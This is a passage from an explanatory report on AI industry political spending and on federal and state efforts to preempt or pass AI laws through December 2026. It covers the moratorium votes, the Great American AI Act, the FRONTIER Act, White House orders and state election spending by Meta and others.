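According to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026), the industry argues that complying with fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. The Senate Commerce Committee also defended the 2025 ban on democratic grounds, writing that a "single state should not have the power to set AI rules" for the whole country. A developer that can't easily offer a different model in each state may follow California's law everywhere, even though voters in Ohio have no say in it.

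The cost argument is weaker for the laws the network has fought hardest. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared New York's RAISE Act with bills on the most advanced models from California and Michigan and found important overlaps. All three would have required large developers to publish their plans for assessing and reducing risks, so a company that had written one such document would have done much of the work for the other two. States introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025, but most bills never become law. Differing rules on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical care, are a more serious burden, especially for small companies.

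Opponents answer that preemption without strong federal rules would leave nobody regulating AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival Public First network, called a White House proposal "Mad Max for the AI industry" in a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which he also heads (MacKenzie, *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*).

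Steinhauser's objection would not apply to a federal law stricter than the state laws it replaced. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether rules should be national than about how strict national rules must be to replace state laws.

### The attempts in Congress

The table lists the main events in order. The last column shows how much the Leading the Future network had spent on federal elections by the time of each event.

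| Date | Who acted | State laws affected | Result | Network's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Congress: moratorium | Most AI laws, for ten years | House passed it, 215–214, in a budget bill; Senate removed it, 99–1 | None (not yet founded) |
| November to December 2025 | Congress: second attempt | Enforcement of AI laws | Dropped | Little or none |
| December 2025 | White House: executive order | None overridden directly | Signed | Little or none |
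| March 2026 | White House: proposals to Congress | Those imposing "undue burdens" | No law | Under $25M |
| June 2026 | Congress: Great American AI Act draft | Laws on developing models, for three years | Narrowed after opposition | Under $25M |
| July 2026 | Congress: FRONTIER Act | New laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure | No House vote by mid-September | About $25M |
| December 2026 | Congress: three frontier AI proposals | No stronger state laws | Pending | $37.6M |

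The House put the moratorium into President Trump's large budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority. But the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget from these bills. The Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explained in June 2025. States would have had to comply with it to get grants from a large broadband program.

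On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The count exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee and had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was sure to fail. But a proposal with anything near majority support would not have lost so heavily.

Leading the Future had no part in this defeat. The earliest large gifts to the network that Citation Needed lists came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz on August 22, more than seven weeks after the vote. The network was partly a response to the failure of ordinary lobbying.

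Republican leaders tried again in November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered adding preemption language to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed the bill in December without it. By then the network had received about $50 million, but it had just started its campaign for a national law and had not yet won or lost a race, so this was an early test of its influence.

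Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious attempt in June 2026, when they published a draft of the Great American AI Act. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argued that Congress had to decide "whether we will build a clear national framework". The network had been using almost the same phrase for months, but Obernolte and Trahan's proposal included federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish their safety frameworks.

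A bipartisan draft AI bill would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. The draft would have displaced a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft.

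Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, said the framework would not work because it left out too many issues, and promised that a Democratic commission would produce its own, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, supported much of the draft and considered it the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the country would be better off without it.

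On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, it would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

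### What came from the White House

Trump backed preemption in July 2025, a month before Leading the Future launched. When he presented his AI Action Plan, he called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states", according to R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. His adviser David Sacks held similar views, and Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at the network's launch that it was expected to agree with him on most points.

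In December 2025, after the second attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. But a president cannot repeal state laws by order, and Trump acknowledged in the text that his administration had to "act with the Congress" to create a national standard.

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendations, which covered preemption, child safety, energy costs, copyright, censorship and job training, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The administration also asked Congress not to create any new body to regulate AI, according to another law firm, Goodwin (2026). The recommendations probably came closer to the network's position than any other official proposal, but Congress did not enact them.

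Direct pressure on a state may have achieved more. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, sponsored a bill on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The administration wrote a letter calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter seems to have mattered, since the bill died after it was sent and Republican legislators had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Trump. Fiefia nonetheless went on to defeat a sitting state senator and will join the state Senate.

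Election spending on Congress did not produce any of this, but other donations may have helped. Campaign Legal Center reports that AI companies and executives gave millions of dollars to Trump's inaugural committee after the 2024 election, and concludes that they got clear "returns" in influence over policy. Andreessen Horowitz also gave to Trump's super PAC. These gifts probably improved the industry's access. They are weaker evidence that the industry changed Trump's mind, because he and Sacks had their own reasons to favor light regulation, including competition with China.

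The White House then became a less reliable ally. Officials had dismissed national security warnings until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Bullock writes that their statements and actions changed remarkably after that. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. By December, the White House had given those developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

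### The bills of December 2026

In early December, members of Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let the regulator limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.
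- **The MONITOR Act** comes from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act** is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan introduced it without Obernolte, though she says they are still talking.

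All three would set a minimum that states could exceed, whereas the network wanted a uniform rule that would bar states from going further. A company might have to satisfy both a new federal regulator and California's legislature. For Leading the Future, that could be worse than having no federal law.

None of the proposals is close to passing. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, and Trump would still have to sign any that passes. But the bargaining has changed since June, when Trahan was willing to suspend some state laws in exchange for federal rules. By December, she and the other sponsors were proposing federal rules without that concession. Democrats will soon control both chambers and have less need to offer it.

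This shift followed the alarm over Mythos and the Democratic victory in November. The network's money neither caused nor prevented it, and the main proposals were further from the network's position than when the spending began. Without that spending, Congress might have moved sooner toward strict rules, but the network's leaders asked for a law and did not get one.

### Why the Senate was harder for AI than for crypto

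Both industries needed a federal statute, and passing one outside a budget bill took at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate. The crypto industry won 18 Democratic votes for the GENIUS Act. In the end, only one senator supported the AI moratorium.

Part of the difference comes from what each industry asked senators to give up. Crypto companies wanted legal status, which required Congress to write rules for a market that had few. Democrats who worried about stablecoins could get some safeguards by voting yes. The AI industry wanted preemption, which would cancel existing state laws. The legislators and governors who passed those laws are often influential in a senator's own party and state, and some, such as Fiefia, are Republicans.

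The two requests also differ in what happens when talks fail. People were already using stablecoins, so even critics of crypto had a reason to compromise. If a preemption bill fails, the state laws remain in force, so senators who like those laws lose nothing by refusing every offer, unless they also want new federal rules.

Crypto companies could also get relief without Congress, because Trump could change the SEC's policy by appointing a new chairman, but he has no such power over California or New York.

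Crypto's advantage had limits, since the broader Clarity Act failed in the Senate with no Democratic votes. A narrow law with safeguards was easier to pass than a broad crypto law or preemption of state AI laws.

The AI network has a better chance of stopping federal rules than of removing state ones. Forty-one senators can block most bills, so a few dozen friendly members could do much to stop a licensing system like Schiff's. But states could still write their own rules if federal bills were blocked, so the network cannot achieve its main goal that way.

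### The turn to state elections

An industry that can't get Congress to override state laws can try to influence the people who write them. Leading the Future planned state super PACs from the start and funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, according to WYSU (2026). But larger technology companies did most of the spending in state races.

In 2025, Meta announced a super PAC for state elections. Brian Rice, its vice president of public policy, cited a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" and said state lawmakers were well placed to keep America ahead in technology, Quartz reported. Meta's commitment grew to $65 million across four super PACs, its largest political effort to date, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Two of the PACs are split by party, as Fairshake's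 affiliates are. Forge the Future Project supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats.

Meta's super PACs began in Texas, where the company was building three AI data centers, and in Illinois, where they entered at least four legislative races. One Meta-backed group spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for state offices, according to The Texas Tribune. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that AI money in state races had passed $20 million by mid-August, most of it from Meta and Google.

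California attracted the most attention because its legislature has led on AI rules and many technology companies are based there. *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on the state's legislative races and helped elect nine business-backed Democrats. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) found that five of the ten biggest-spending committees had received technology money. Total outside spending on legislative races reached $128 million by late October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022.

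Not all of this was about AI, since the large donors also included Uber, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen, all of whom have other interests in the state. Critics told Johnson and Kimelman that technology companies were trying to buy the legislature, while the industry said it was advocating for itself like any other interest group.

The results in California resemble those in the congressional races. The technology-funded groups won mostly by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*. In one contested race north of San Francisco, a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting a county supervisor against Jackie Elward, a progressive Democrat backed by unions. The spending became a central issue in the campaign, and Elward won.

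California's races may matter more for AI law than anything the industry won in Congress. Democrats dominate the state legislature, so replacing a few progressives with business-friendly Democrats can decide whether a bill passes, and weaker California laws would leave Congress less to override. The new members' votes in 2027 will give the first evidence of whether the races had this effect.

Fairshake appears not to have made the same shift. Its reported spending went to congressional races. Michigan Public noted that Larsen, whose company helps fund Fairshake, separately spent millions on state and local races in California. Fairshake had less reason to spend on such races because its donors' main dispute was with federal regulators. It did punish Illinois state legislator La Shawn Ford for a state vote by advertising against him, but it waited until he ran for Congress, as the AI network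 did with Alex Bores.
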